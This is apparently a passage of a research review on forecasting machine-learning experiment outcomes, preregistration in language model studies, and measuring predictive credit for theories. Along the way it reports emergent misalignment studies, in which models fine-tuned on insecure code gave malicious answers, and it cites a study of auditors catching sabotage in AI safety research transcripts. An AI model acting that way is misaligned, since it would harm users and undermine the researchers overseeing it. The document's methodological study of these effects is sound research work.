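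Schreiber and Goldstein's paired runs showed that repeating an experiment matters just as much when the outcome is a behavior. Someone who correctly predicts the result of a single run may have been lucky with the random seed.

In a separate part of *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early before seeing the results. It used its computing budget about 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. The model also read more widely, so the predictions might explain little of any real gain.

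### Knowing which forecasts to trust

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasters know when they are likely to be right, which can make even a usually wrong forecaster useful. They used 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025 to avoid results that the models had already read. Models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%.

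Sehwag and colleagues also asked the forecasters to rate how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

Suppose an expert considers 100 planned experiments. She correctly predicts 80% of the 20 she finds most predictable and 5% of the other 80, or 20 in total. A model with 20% accuracy on both groups also predicts 20 correctly. The expert could skip the 20 experiments she finds most predictable and be wrong about only four of them, but the model's user has no good way to choose which experiments to skip.

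If both forecasters state their true chance of being right on each question, the expert's average Brier loss is 0.07 and the model's is 0.16.

Wen and colleagues asked researchers for a choice and a reason, but not a probability. The researchers may have known which of their answers were guesses, and recording their confidence would have shown whether they did.

### A trial that most experts expected to go the other way

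Forecasters can also be confident, agree with one another and all be wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. The researchers, from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI tools.

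Becker and colleagues asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to forecast the result. They gave the experts detailed information about the trial, including the software projects and how many of the programmers had used AI tools before. On average, the economics experts predicted that AI would reduce the time per task by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers expected a 24% reduction.

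Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, although the experts had predicted they would take less time. A forecast of no effect would have missed by 19 percentage points, about a third of the experts' average miss.

Becker and colleagues paid the experts for accuracy, offering most of them up to $50 and about a third of them up to $100, with a deduction that grew with the square of the error. The payment couldn't fall below zero, so once a forecast was far enough off to earn nothing, a larger error didn't reduce the payment further. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this made the scoring rule improper.

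Although 88 experts took part, the trial tested only one main forecast, and most of the experts probably relied on the same evidence. Earlier studies had found that AI tools made programmers faster, often on small artificial tasks. The trial used large, mature projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years, so they had less to gain from AI help.

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones but were wrong about the effect of the AI tools. Their estimates of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. After the trial they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The experts would have scored better on a forecasting question resolved by the programmers' impressions.

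The result applies to the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for 10 of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. For the original programmers, the interval runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, so the machine learning experts' forecast would have been at its edge.

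METR considers these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and AI was likely helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before.

A survey that METR (2026) published in May suggests the same, though its results are self-reported. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

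Whatever the true speedup is now, the experts' forecast was about a particular trial with particular tools, and it was wrong.

### Why AI systems seem to do better in social science

AI systems have done well at predicting experiments on people. In a test on a single behavioral science study, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*).

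In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had the model simulate how various people would answer under each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in the model's training data.

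The team published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026, with Ashokkumar as first author, covering 469 effects and more than 119,000 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's combined forecasts, and its correlations stayed high for studies that were not yet public when its training data ended. But it overestimated effect sizes, as human experts often do. On 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, its correlations were lower but comparable to those of combined expert forecasts.

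A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to an R² of about 0.72, well above the 0.49 that Opus 5.5 achieved on machine learning ideas, but the figures aren't directly comparable. A forecaster can get a high correlation across 70 different experiments by telling strong treatments from weak ones. In Wen and colleagues' pairs, both methods were serious attempts at the same problem, so the forecaster had to judge a smaller difference.

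GPT-4 also had an advantage in the social science experiments because it had learned from an enormous amount of writing by people like the participants and could produce the answers such people might give. No comparable body of writing, apart from the research literature, describes what happens when someone adds a term to a training program.

### From predicting scores to predicting behavior

These studies are better evidence of how well forecasters choose between methods than of how well they foresee a model's behavior. A forecaster who is asked which of two training methods will score higher already knows the possible answers. In the insecure-code experiment, the hard part was thinking of the outcome at all. A researcher who was good at predicting which method scores higher might never have considered that a model trained on insecure code would praise Hitler.

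In *SciPredict*, models were generally most accurate on multiple-choice questions, less accurate when they had to describe the outcome in their own words, and least accurate when they had to give a number. This suggests that multiple-choice accuracy is likely to overstate how well a forecaster would answer an open question about behavior.

The percentages also have different baselines. Random guessing is right half the time on Wen and colleagues' pairs, but if only one in ten fine-tuning experiments produced a broad change in behavior, always predicting "no effect" would be right 90% of the time. Opus 5.5's 82% accuracy in predicting the direction of a change would fall below that baseline.

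The best AI forecaster in Wen and colleagues' study depended on thousands of past results. Papers that compare methods nearly always report benchmark scores in tables, which a program can collect. Reports of strange model behavior differ in their questions, judges and definitions, and researchers are less likely to write up an experiment in which nothing strange happened. A system fine-tuned on those reports might learn to predict strange behavior in every experiment.

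The three strongest models in Bansal and colleagues' study predicted less well when they saw a description of the idea without the code, although the differences were mostly within the margin of error. People forecasting a fine-tuning experiment should likewise see some of the training examples, because they can't tell from a phrase like "insecure code" whether the user asked for it.

There is also some direct evidence that AI safety experiments are hard to predict. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), three or four researchers forecast the results of each of six such experiments beforehand, and most of their answers were not fully correct.

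Turner, Soligo and colleagues took the surprise at emergent misalignment as a sign of an alarming gap in the understanding of alignment. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that much of that gap is in predicting machine learning experiments of any kind. The researchers in their study couldn't reliably tell which of two methods in their own specialty would score higher, a question unrelated to a model's character.

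## Registering hypotheses and tests in language model studies, 2023 to 2026

If researchers struggle to predict which of two methods will score higher, a paper in which every hypothesis was correct deserves some suspicion. The experimenter may have foreseen her results, or she may have adjusted the prompts and settings until the results matched her hypotheses. Readers can't tell which happened unless she registered her plan before seeing the data.

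Many social scientists register their plans. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86% of the 519 researchers surveyed had registered at least one study. The practice is newer in language model research, where experimenters have more choices and can try most of them for almost no money.

### Why cheap experiments invite searching

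P-hacking is trying one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. Psychologists have plenty of freedom to do this, but each new experiment requires money and time. Researchers who run benchmark tests of AI systems have less freedom because the questions and scoring are fixed, although the tests are cheap to repeat.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that behavior experiments on AI systems are flexible and cheap. Researchers can change the wording of the prompt, the model, the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), how they treat refusals, or how they define the outcome, and each new attempt takes seconds and costs pennies.

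Suppose a treatment has no effect, and each version of the experiment has a 5% chance of showing one anyway. A researcher who runs 20 independent versions and reports the best result has a 64% chance of a false finding.

Vaccaro showed how much a researcher's choices can affect results by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to none to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed the human-like effect and present them as proof that the finding was robust.

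This can all happen without dishonesty. A researcher who gets odd answers will naturally improve her prompt, and she is likely to stop when the answers look right.

Fine-tuning adds to the compute an experiment needs, but asking the trained model another question takes almost none. Researchers can therefore search for an effect most easily by changing the questions.

### The 2023 template for predictive models

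Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for registration in machine learning in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. It concerned programs that predict an outcome from data, such as who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Researchers usually guard against false success by holding back some data and testing the finished program on it once. Hofman and colleagues argued that this isn't enough, because researchers can also choose the problem after seeing which version of it works.

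Their example is predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A program can be nearly 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten reposts, because very few posts do. On the same data, a program that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both could publish the first result as a success and omit the second.

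Hofman and colleagues' template has two stages. Before training any model, researchers register the question, outcome, inputs, data split, success metric and baselines. They register again after choosing a final model, before running it on the held-out data.

Hofman and colleagues then interviewed machine learning researchers who had used the template in a practice exercise. They concluded that several of them might have reported biased results without it. This is a judgment about what people might otherwise have done, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with researchers who didn't use the template.

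Vaccaro notes that the prompts in behavior experiments are usually written for one study, with no separate test set held back. These experiments therefore depend more on registration.

### What the plan has to fix

The table shows a plan for an invented experiment on whether fine-tuning a model on bad gardening advice makes it broadly harmful. Most entries follow Vaccaro's template.

| What to fix | Example | What the experimenter could otherwise do |
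|---|---|---|
| Model | One open model, identified by a code calculated from its exact weights | Test six models and report one |
| Training | 6,000 examples, one pass through the data, a stated learning rate, three random seeds | Train until the effect appears |
| Prompts | The full text of 50 questions and any hidden instructions | Drop questions that draw harmless answers |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, 100 answers per question, a maximum length | Keep sampling until the difference is significant |
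| Grader | A dated version of the judge model, its full instructions and the cut-off for "harmful" | Move the cut-off |
| Exclusions | Drop incoherent answers, count refusals as harmless | Decide after reading the answers |
| Primary measure | Difference in harmful answers between models trained on bad and good gardening advice | Report whichever measure changed most |
| Result against the hypothesis | The 95% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below 3 percentage points | Describe a tiny effect as "subtle" |
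| Pilot history | 15 earlier sets of questions, tried on two models | Present the last set as the first |

A company can update the model behind a product name such as "GPT-4o", so the name alone doesn't identify the model. For models accessed through a company's servers, Vaccaro recommends recording the exact version and the date of use. She also wants researchers to copy prompts word for word, since small changes in wording or format can change the answers.

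The rules for excluding responses can matter as much as the prompts. Betley's team had a sensible reason to raise the required coherence score for its base models, but such a change can alter the measured rate, so researchers should state in their plan what would justify it.

A plan can easily omit the result that would count against the hypothesis. "No significant difference" is a poor standard for failure, because a small experiment may find none even when the effect is large. The gardening plan instead requires enough data to rule out an effect of 3 points.

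From a study's pilot history, readers can learn how much the experimenter searched before registering a plan. Vaccaro says testing fifteen prompts before registering one is not necessarily wrong. Readers should still know about the other fourteen, because the experimenter may have kept the fifteenth for producing the result she expected.

### Checking when the plan was written

Readers also need a way to check when a plan was written. For the third study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers stored their plan in a private repository and published the plan's hash, a short code calculated from the file. Any edit to the file would change the code, so readers who later receive a copy can tell whether it is the same plan. But the researchers acknowledge that readers have to trust them about when it was written.

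*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports a stricter procedure, in which the researchers sealed their plan with outside timestamping services before generating the random assignments. They had also written the sentence they would publish for each possible verdict, which left them little room to soften a disappointing result.

Researchers who didn't register their studies can still help readers by saying so. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) contains two unregistered studies. The researchers disclose that they wrote the first study's hypotheses in their present form after they knew all its results, and they ask readers to treat that study's analyses as exploratory.

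*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) matches each analysis to its entry in the registration and lists later deviations and their effects on the results. This should satisfy most of the economists in Imai and colleagues' survey, who would let researchers deviate as much as they want if they document and explain the changes. Someone still has to compare the paper with the plan, and 70% of respondents said they did this at least some of the time when reviewing.

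### Six percent or twenty percent

The emergent misalignment study shows how much the choice of questions can affect results. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions and 20% of the time on eight selected ones, and the 20% became the headline figure.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reprints the eight questions. Six ask the model for one wish, three philosophical thoughts, a way to make a quick buck, its plans as ruler of the world, guests for a historical dinner party and its real views on gender roles. In the other two, one user feels bored and another has had enough of her husband. None requests anything harmful, but several give a malicious model an obvious chance to suggest harm.

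The model misbehaved 20% of the time on questions that bring out the behavior well, and 6% of the time on a wider set that the team chose without knowing the answers. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the team did not draw the questions at random from real conversations. A thoroughly evil model would not necessarily score 100% either, since it could answer these questions without revealing itself, as Evans told Filan.

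Schreiber and Goldstein criticize the reliance on the eight questions, which the original team chose for "showcasing interesting behavior". They take the gap between 6% and 20% as a sign of selection effects.

Selecting the questions that draw the most misaligned answers can raise the reported rate, both because some questions draw more of them than others and because of luck. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 6% of the time to every one of 48 questions, and a team collects 20 answers to each. The eight questions with the most misaligned answers will show a rate of about 14%, although they are no different from the rest. The team can remove the effect of luck by collecting new answers to the selected questions.

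The selection didn't create the effect, however. Evans told Filan that the original GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers in thousands of samples, and that a model trained on secure code might give them 1 or 2% of the time. Even 6% is well above both rates, though close to the jailbroken model's. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, misalignment rose on all six of their tests. The increase was 13.4 percentage points on their own set of 240 sentences and 23.1 on a test of deception.

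The eight questions are still useful for detecting the effect. A researcher needs roughly 200 answers from each model to distinguish a 6% rate from a 1% rate, and about 40 to distinguish a 20% rate from a 1% rate. Later researchers who reuse the eight questions unchanged also have questions that were fixed before their own experiments, but they shouldn't report the result as the model's overall rate of misbehavior.

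Questions that work well on one model may not work on another. A forum critic reported that one of the original study's Qwen models gave misaligned answers 4 to 5% of the time on both sets of questions, so the ones that stood out for GPT-4o did not stand out for that model.

### Registering for the next model

Ordinary registration has a weakness when the model is already available. A researcher can run the experiment in private, see the results and then register the plan as though she hadn't. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a way around this. Thomas and Gligorić are at Johns Hopkins University and Shah is at Carnegie Mellon. Their procedure, published in June 2026, works as follows:

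1. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, trying whatever she likes.
2. She registers the finished procedure and a rule that says which future models are eligible.
3. She waits until a company releases an eligible model.
4. She runs the registered analysis on the first one and treats that as the confirmatory result.

A researcher who registers her plan before a model exists can't have adjusted her settings to suit that model. Her rule for which models are eligible has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also cover what happens if a new family appears or the model gives too many unusable answers.

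They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model sorted 100 scientific peer reviews into human-written and AI-generated. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had access to such models, so the true share of AI-generated reviews was 0%. In the other, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. It should have chosen the second day about half the time.

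Thomas and colleagues ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, although Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results. They used 11 configurations of prompts and settings. One prompt included a hint that polished wording might be a sign of AI, and others had the model process ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether each successful configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

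| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5 to 87.5% | 58.2 to 83.7% |
| Share of all usable results that counted as hacks | 12% | 24% |

*The last row is a count from the results that Thomas and colleagues published for each model and configuration.*

That row affects how the others should be read. In the diary task, 24% of all results counted as hacks. If a hack's success on one model were unrelated to its success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over. The actual figure was 72.7%, so most of these hacks may have been luck. Someone tossing a fair coin 100 times will get at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, which only two of the 184 usable diary results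 reached. They chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts.

A procedure that filters out lucky results is useful, but repeating the analysis with the same model on 100 new diary pairs might have filtered out about as many. In the review task, hacks carried over 26% of the time, about twice the overall rate, which is better evidence that some hacks persist. Four of the six that carried over used batches of ten reviews.

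Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure, registering their plan on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, GPT-5.4, failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%. Among the diary configurations, one of the six that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Grok 4.20, compared with two of the five that had not worked on GPT-5.4.

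A dishonest researcher could try to improve her odds by registering the configuration that had worked most strongly or most often, but the procedure still blocked at least 60% of hacks chosen this way. She could also register many plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. AsPredicted makes this harder by blocking near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework does so by making registrations public after a delay.

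Using a newer model without registering wouldn't give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that worked, so a researcher free to search could have found one.

Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model.

### The cost when models really differ

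Thomas and colleagues' tasks use language models to measure other things, such as the calories in a day's meals. The meals contain the same calories whichever model reads the diary, so a finding that disappears with the next model is suspect. Behavior experiments study the model itself, so different results from two models can both be right. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code could make GPT-4o malicious but leave the next model unchanged.

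Thomas and colleagues checked whether their procedure would miss real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day was lower in 55 to 95% of pairs, and the next model detected the difference about as often as the original model did on a second attempt. But this effect was in the diaries, where every competent model could find it, so the check can't show whether the procedure would miss an effect that only some models have.

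Emergent misalignment is an effect of this kind. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, insecure code produced it in only seven of the 24 runs on open models (29%). Suppose a reader gives a new finding a 50% chance of being real, and a test on another model has a 29% chance of passing if the finding is real and a 5% chance if it is false. A pass should raise her confidence to about 85%, but a failure should lower it only to about 43%. The team would have waited for a test that was likely to fail and would provide little evidence if it did.

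A team could narrow the rule to models where it expects the effect, such as those with more than 200 billion parameters. It could also register the next five models and predict how many will show the effect, which makes the differences between models part of the hypothesis. In either case, the team may have to wait longer than ten days, because a fine-tuning experiment needs a new model that outsiders are allowed to train.

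A cheaper test is to register new training runs of the same model with different random seeds and new questions. If the effect disappears, the original result probably depended on a lucky run or on the choice of questions. If it remains, researchers can test the next model to see how general it is.

The next-model rule is well suited to choosing the judge that sorts the answers in a behavior experiment, because the judge is a measuring instrument, like the models that read the diaries. A team could register its scoring instructions and then use the first eligible judge released afterwards to score the answers, whichever model produced them.

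### How far AI safety research has adopted these habits

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles. Under this code, researchers would register hypotheses and analysis plans, report negative results and commission at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim. Navaie argues that AI safety needs stricter standards than other AI research because it has to show that something harmful won't happen, which a few successful tests can't establish.

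Navaie registered a plan to measure current practice by examining a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas. Two people will check each paper for tests of worst-case behavior, openness about methods and materials, independent verification, a discussion of remaining risks, and complete reporting of results.

So far there is only a pilot, in which Navaie alone checked ten papers. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty and four reported worst-case tests. One met the standard for openness and one for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim.

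The 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8%, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could have it, although Navaie concludes that it can't be common in the field. Only one person coded the ten papers, so it's not yet known whether another reader would have judged them the same way. None of the five markers is about preregistration alone, so the pilot doesn't show how often alignment researchers register their studies.

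Navaie says the pilot is no substitute for the full study, but the paper's abstract describes its analysis as grounded in a preregistered baseline. That description gives the paper too much credit, because most of the registered work remains to be done. Navaie also plans to include the ten pilot papers in the final sample. If that sample has 30 papers, a third of them will have been seen before the main study began.

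### Exploring first and registering afterwards

The main objection to registration is that the best findings often come from unplanned exploration. Betley's team, for example, found emergent misalignment by accident while studying something else. If the team had asked only the questions in a registered plan, it would not have asked a model trained on insecure code which guests it would invite to dinner. Imai and colleagues found a similar worry among economists, who gave the need to explore their data as one of the main reasons not to register, and many of whom expected registration to reduce creativity.

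Researchers can explore without registering anything, then register a test of what they find. In Vaccaro's template, researchers label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory and report both. Imai and colleagues marked every unplanned test in their paper as "unregistered exploratory" and reminded readers that these tests carried limited weight.

Betley's team came close to following this order. After finding the effect informally, the team registered a wider set of questions in advance and measured a rate of 6% on them. These questions gave a better idea of how far the effect extends.

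A team that waits for the second test before publishing may lose credit for the discovery to a faster rival. It can avoid this by publishing the exploratory result, clearly labeled as exploratory, together with the registration for the second test. For a fine-tuning experiment, that test may take only a few more training runs.

According to Imai and colleagues, critics in psychology raise a harder objection, that registration does little to strengthen the theory behind a study. For example, Betley's team could register an exact repeat of the insecure-code experiment and would probably see the effect again. But the effect would appear whether the training had given the model a malicious character or had changed it in some other way, so the repeat would not help anyone choose between those explanations.

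## Measuring what a psychological theory adds to a forecast

Researchers can compare rival explanations of a result by measuring how much each one helps people predict experiments that nobody has run yet.

Measuring what a psychological theory adds to a forecast requires comparing forecasts made with the theory to forecasts made without it, while keeping everything else the same. A forecaster's accuracy alone is not enough. Suppose a researcher who thinks of chatbots as characters is good at predicting what fine-tuning will do. Her theory may be the reason, but she may also have run fifty such experiments and remember which models change easily. In that case, she would predict just as well without the theory.

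In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the errors of AI forecasters with and without an explanation. Predictive credit is the reduction in forecast error that comes from having the explanation.

### One forecaster, three briefings

In Ning and colleagues' design, the same forecaster predicts the same experiment from three different briefings:

- The description (D) covers the starting point and the planned change, with no explanation.
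- The matched briefing (M) adds an explanation, written for this experiment, of what the change should do and why.
- The borrowed briefing (S, for "shuffled") adds an explanation written for a different case.

Once the result is in, they score each forecast and calculate two gains:

gain over the description = loss(D) − loss(M)

gain over the borrowed explanation = loss(S) − loss(M)

A positive gain means the matched explanation helped. The borrowed explanation serves as a control because almost any explanation might improve a forecast, for instance by making the forecaster expect a larger effect. If a borrowed one helps just as much, the forecaster didn't need the details about this experiment. But a borrowed explanation can also mislead, which makes the matched one look good by comparison, so the matched explanation should also have to improve on the plain description.

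In one case, a program was learning to predict which chemicals would be active in a laboratory test. Its score was the chance that it would rank a random active chemical above a random inactive one. The planned change was to describe each molecule by larger fragments. The matched explanation predicted that the score would fall by 1.0 percentage point because the program would confuse different fragments. The borrowed explanation, which came from a run of the same change with another random seed, predicted a rise of 1.2 points because larger fragments would capture more of the molecule's ring structure.

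The score fell by 2.0 points. The forecaster had predicted a fall of 0.3 points from the description, a fall of 1.3 from the matched briefing and a rise of 0.1 from the borrowed one, so its errors were about 1.7, 0.7 and 2.1 points. The matched briefing's two gains were 1.0 point over the description and 1.4 points over the borrowed briefing. Ning and colleagues picked this example before looking at its outcome, but it turned out to be unusually favorable.

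### What 336 cases showed

Ning and colleagues ran three studies with 336 cases in total. Of these, 120 used artificial data, 72 used Tox21, a public dataset of laboratory tests on chemicals, and 144 used OpenML, a public collection of prediction tasks such as estimating house prices. The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the explanations. It also made two forecasts for each briefing, starting afresh each time, before Ning and colleagues opened the results.

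The studies are useful here as a trial of the method. Their experiments changed small prediction programs, so the studies were not about the behavior of language models, and no people made forecasts.

They did not confirm that explanations made forecasts more accurate. The table shows the Tox21 results, including a repeat in which V4 Flash, another model in the same family, read the same explanations.

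| Forecaster | Briefing | Gap between its two forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | Description | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| V4 Pro | Matched | 0.36 | 2.04 |
| V4 Pro | Borrowed | 0.41 | 2.02 |
| V4 Flash | Description | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| V4 Flash | Matched | 0.28 | 2.02 |
| V4 Flash | Borrowed | 0.29 | 2.01 |

*All figures are in percentage points of the program's score.*

Explanations cut the disagreement between repeated forecasts by about 60%, whether or not they belonged to the case being forecast. V4 Pro's errors hardly changed, and V4 Flash's rose slightly. The forecasts likely agreed more in part because the explanations contained numerical predictions, which gave both forecasts the same starting point. In a follow-up, showing V4 Flash only the numbers also seemed to bring its forecasts closer together, although that result was exploratory.

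Readers should be cautious about agreement among people who share a theory. If five persona theorists all expect a result, they may be starting from the same idea.

In the OpenML study, a program was supposed to sort each explanation into six fields, such as the predicted direction and what would prove it wrong, but it left 78 of the 144 forms empty. Ning and colleagues later gave V4 Flash the full text of every explanation. Its average error was 0.0826 with the description, 0.0831 with the matched explanation and 0.0820 with the borrowed one, so the missing text doesn't account for the lack of improvement.

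In the study with artificial data, matched explanations beat borrowed ones on one of two measures of the program's performance, but their gain over the plain description was small enough that it could be due to chance. The explanations also doubled the width of the forecaster's 80% ranges for the program's accuracy, yet those ranges contained the result only 61% of the time, up from 59%.

In the other two studies, the borrowed explanations were a demanding comparison because they came from the same task and the same change. The two cases had effects in the same direction in 27 of the 36 Tox21 pairs, so an explanation of one would often fit the other.

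The forecaster may also have gained little from the explanations because it had, in effect, written them itself. If V4 Pro could work out from a description why a change should help, it could use that reasoning in its forecast without reading an explanation. An explanation is more likely to help when its author knows something the forecaster doesn't.

### An explanation that did help

Ning and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a useful explanation by writing one they knew to be true. They built 20 pairs of artificial tasks, with one task in each pair following a straight-line rule and the other a curved one. The planned change was to give the program the squares of its inputs, which raised its accuracy by an average of 11.4 percentage points in the curved tasks and lowered it by 1.1 in the straight-line tasks. Which kind of task it was could be learned from the explanation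 but not from the description.

V4 Flash's average error was 6.39 points with the description, 3.80 with the true explanation, and 8.15 with a false explanation taken from the other task in the pair. The true explanation reduced the error by 2.60 points compared with the description. The gap between the true and false explanations was larger, at 4.36 points, because the false explanation increased the error by about 1.76 points compared with the description.

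The forecaster's repeated predictions also differed from each other more when it had the true explanation (1.28 points) than when it didn't (0.77). In the Tox21 study, explanations made forecasts more consistent but no more accurate, and here the opposite happened. Researchers therefore have to wait for the outcome before they can judge whether an explanation is any good.

This test was easy because the explanation nearly revealed the answer. It shows that the forecaster could use a strong clue, but a psychological theory is unlikely to provide one that strong.

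### The design applied to a persona theory

To see how the method could test a persona theory, suppose a team plans to fine-tune a model on job references that leave out the candidate's serious faults. The team wants to know whether the model will then hide its own mistakes in at least 10% of its answers to a fixed set of questions.

The description names the model and includes all the questions and some of the training examples. In the matched explanation, a persona theorist argues that someone who leaves out serious faults puts pleasing people before honesty, and would probably hide their own mistakes too. The borrowed explanation is the same theorist's account of the bird-name experiment, in which the model comes to resemble someone from the 19th century.

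The forecaster gives the behavior a 30% chance after reading the description, 60% with the matched explanation and 45% with the borrowed one. The table shows the Brier losses.

| Briefing | Forecast | Loss if the behavior appears | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description (D) | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Matched (M) | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Borrowed (S) | 45% | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |

The behavior appears. The gain over the description is 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33, and the gain over the borrowed explanation is 0.3025 − 0.16 = 0.1425. The borrowed explanation alone accounts for more than half of the first gain, even though it was about birds. It presumably reminded the forecaster that a narrow habit can spread, which a person could learn without believing anything about characters. Only the remaining 0.1425 depends on what the theorist said about job references.

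If the behavior hadn't appeared, the matched explanation would have made the forecast worse by 0.27. The explanation therefore helps on average only if the behavior appears in more than 45% of experiments like this one.

The team would have to change the procedure if the forecasters were people. A researcher can't forget an explanation after reading it, so each one should see only one briefing per experiment, chosen at random. An AI forecaster can start afresh with each briefing, but it may have read about persona theories during training, and a human expert may have read about them too. In either case, the forecast from the description already benefits somewhat from the theory, so the measured gain will be too small.

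The borrowed explanation tests whether the details matter. To test whether another theory would have helped as much, the team could also add a fourth briefing with a rival theorist's explanation of the same experiment.

### How many experiments it would take

A single gain of 0.33 is weak evidence for the same reason that a single successful forecast is. Suppose a persona theory reduces the Brier loss by 0.05 on average, and the gains from single experiments have a standard deviation of 0.25. This spread is realistic, since the gain in the job-reference example is either 0.33 or −0.27, which gives a standard deviation of 0.30 if half of such experiments succeed.

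The standard error of the average gain is 0.25/√n, where n is the number of independent experiments. For the expected gain to be two standard errors above zero,

n = (2 × 0.25 / 0.05)² = 100.

Even then the team would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result, because the measured gain will fall below 0.05 about half the time. For an 80% chance, it needs

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.25 / 0.05)² ≈ 196.

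A gain of 0.05 may also be optimistic. In Bosse and colleagues' test on world events, the strongest AI forecaster beat the weakest by 0.045. When they broke each question into smaller ones, the loss fell from 0.141 to 0.132, a gain of 0.009. If a persona theory improved forecasts by 0.02 with the same spread, the team would need 1,225 experiments.

Forecasts can be cheap. The AI calls for Ning and colleagues' three main studies cost about $18. Running about 200 fine-tuning experiments that differ enough to count separately is the expensive part.

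### Experiments that resemble each other

Predictions about experiments that use the same model or similar training data tend to be right or wrong together. If a persona theory correctly predicts how a model behaves after training on one set of bad medical advice, it will probably be right about a second set too. An analyst who counts the two predictions as independent will be too confident in the result.

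Suppose a team asks ten questions about each of 20 experiments, and the gains on questions from the same experiment have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 questions then provide about as much information as 54 independent ones, because the number of questions must be divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. To match 196 independent questions, the team would need about 73 experiments with ten questions each.

Ning and colleagues avoided this mistake by treating the 24 OpenML tasks, rather than the 144 cases, as the independent units. One task can still dominate the average. A dataset on Brazilian houses accounted for six of the 144 cases but 37% of the total error when the forecaster had only the description. For behavior experiments, an analyst should at least group the results by model and by type of training data, and check whether the gain remains when any one group is left out.

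The 426 combinations in *Alignment Forecasting* share models and training datasets, so they too contain less information than 426 separate experiments would.

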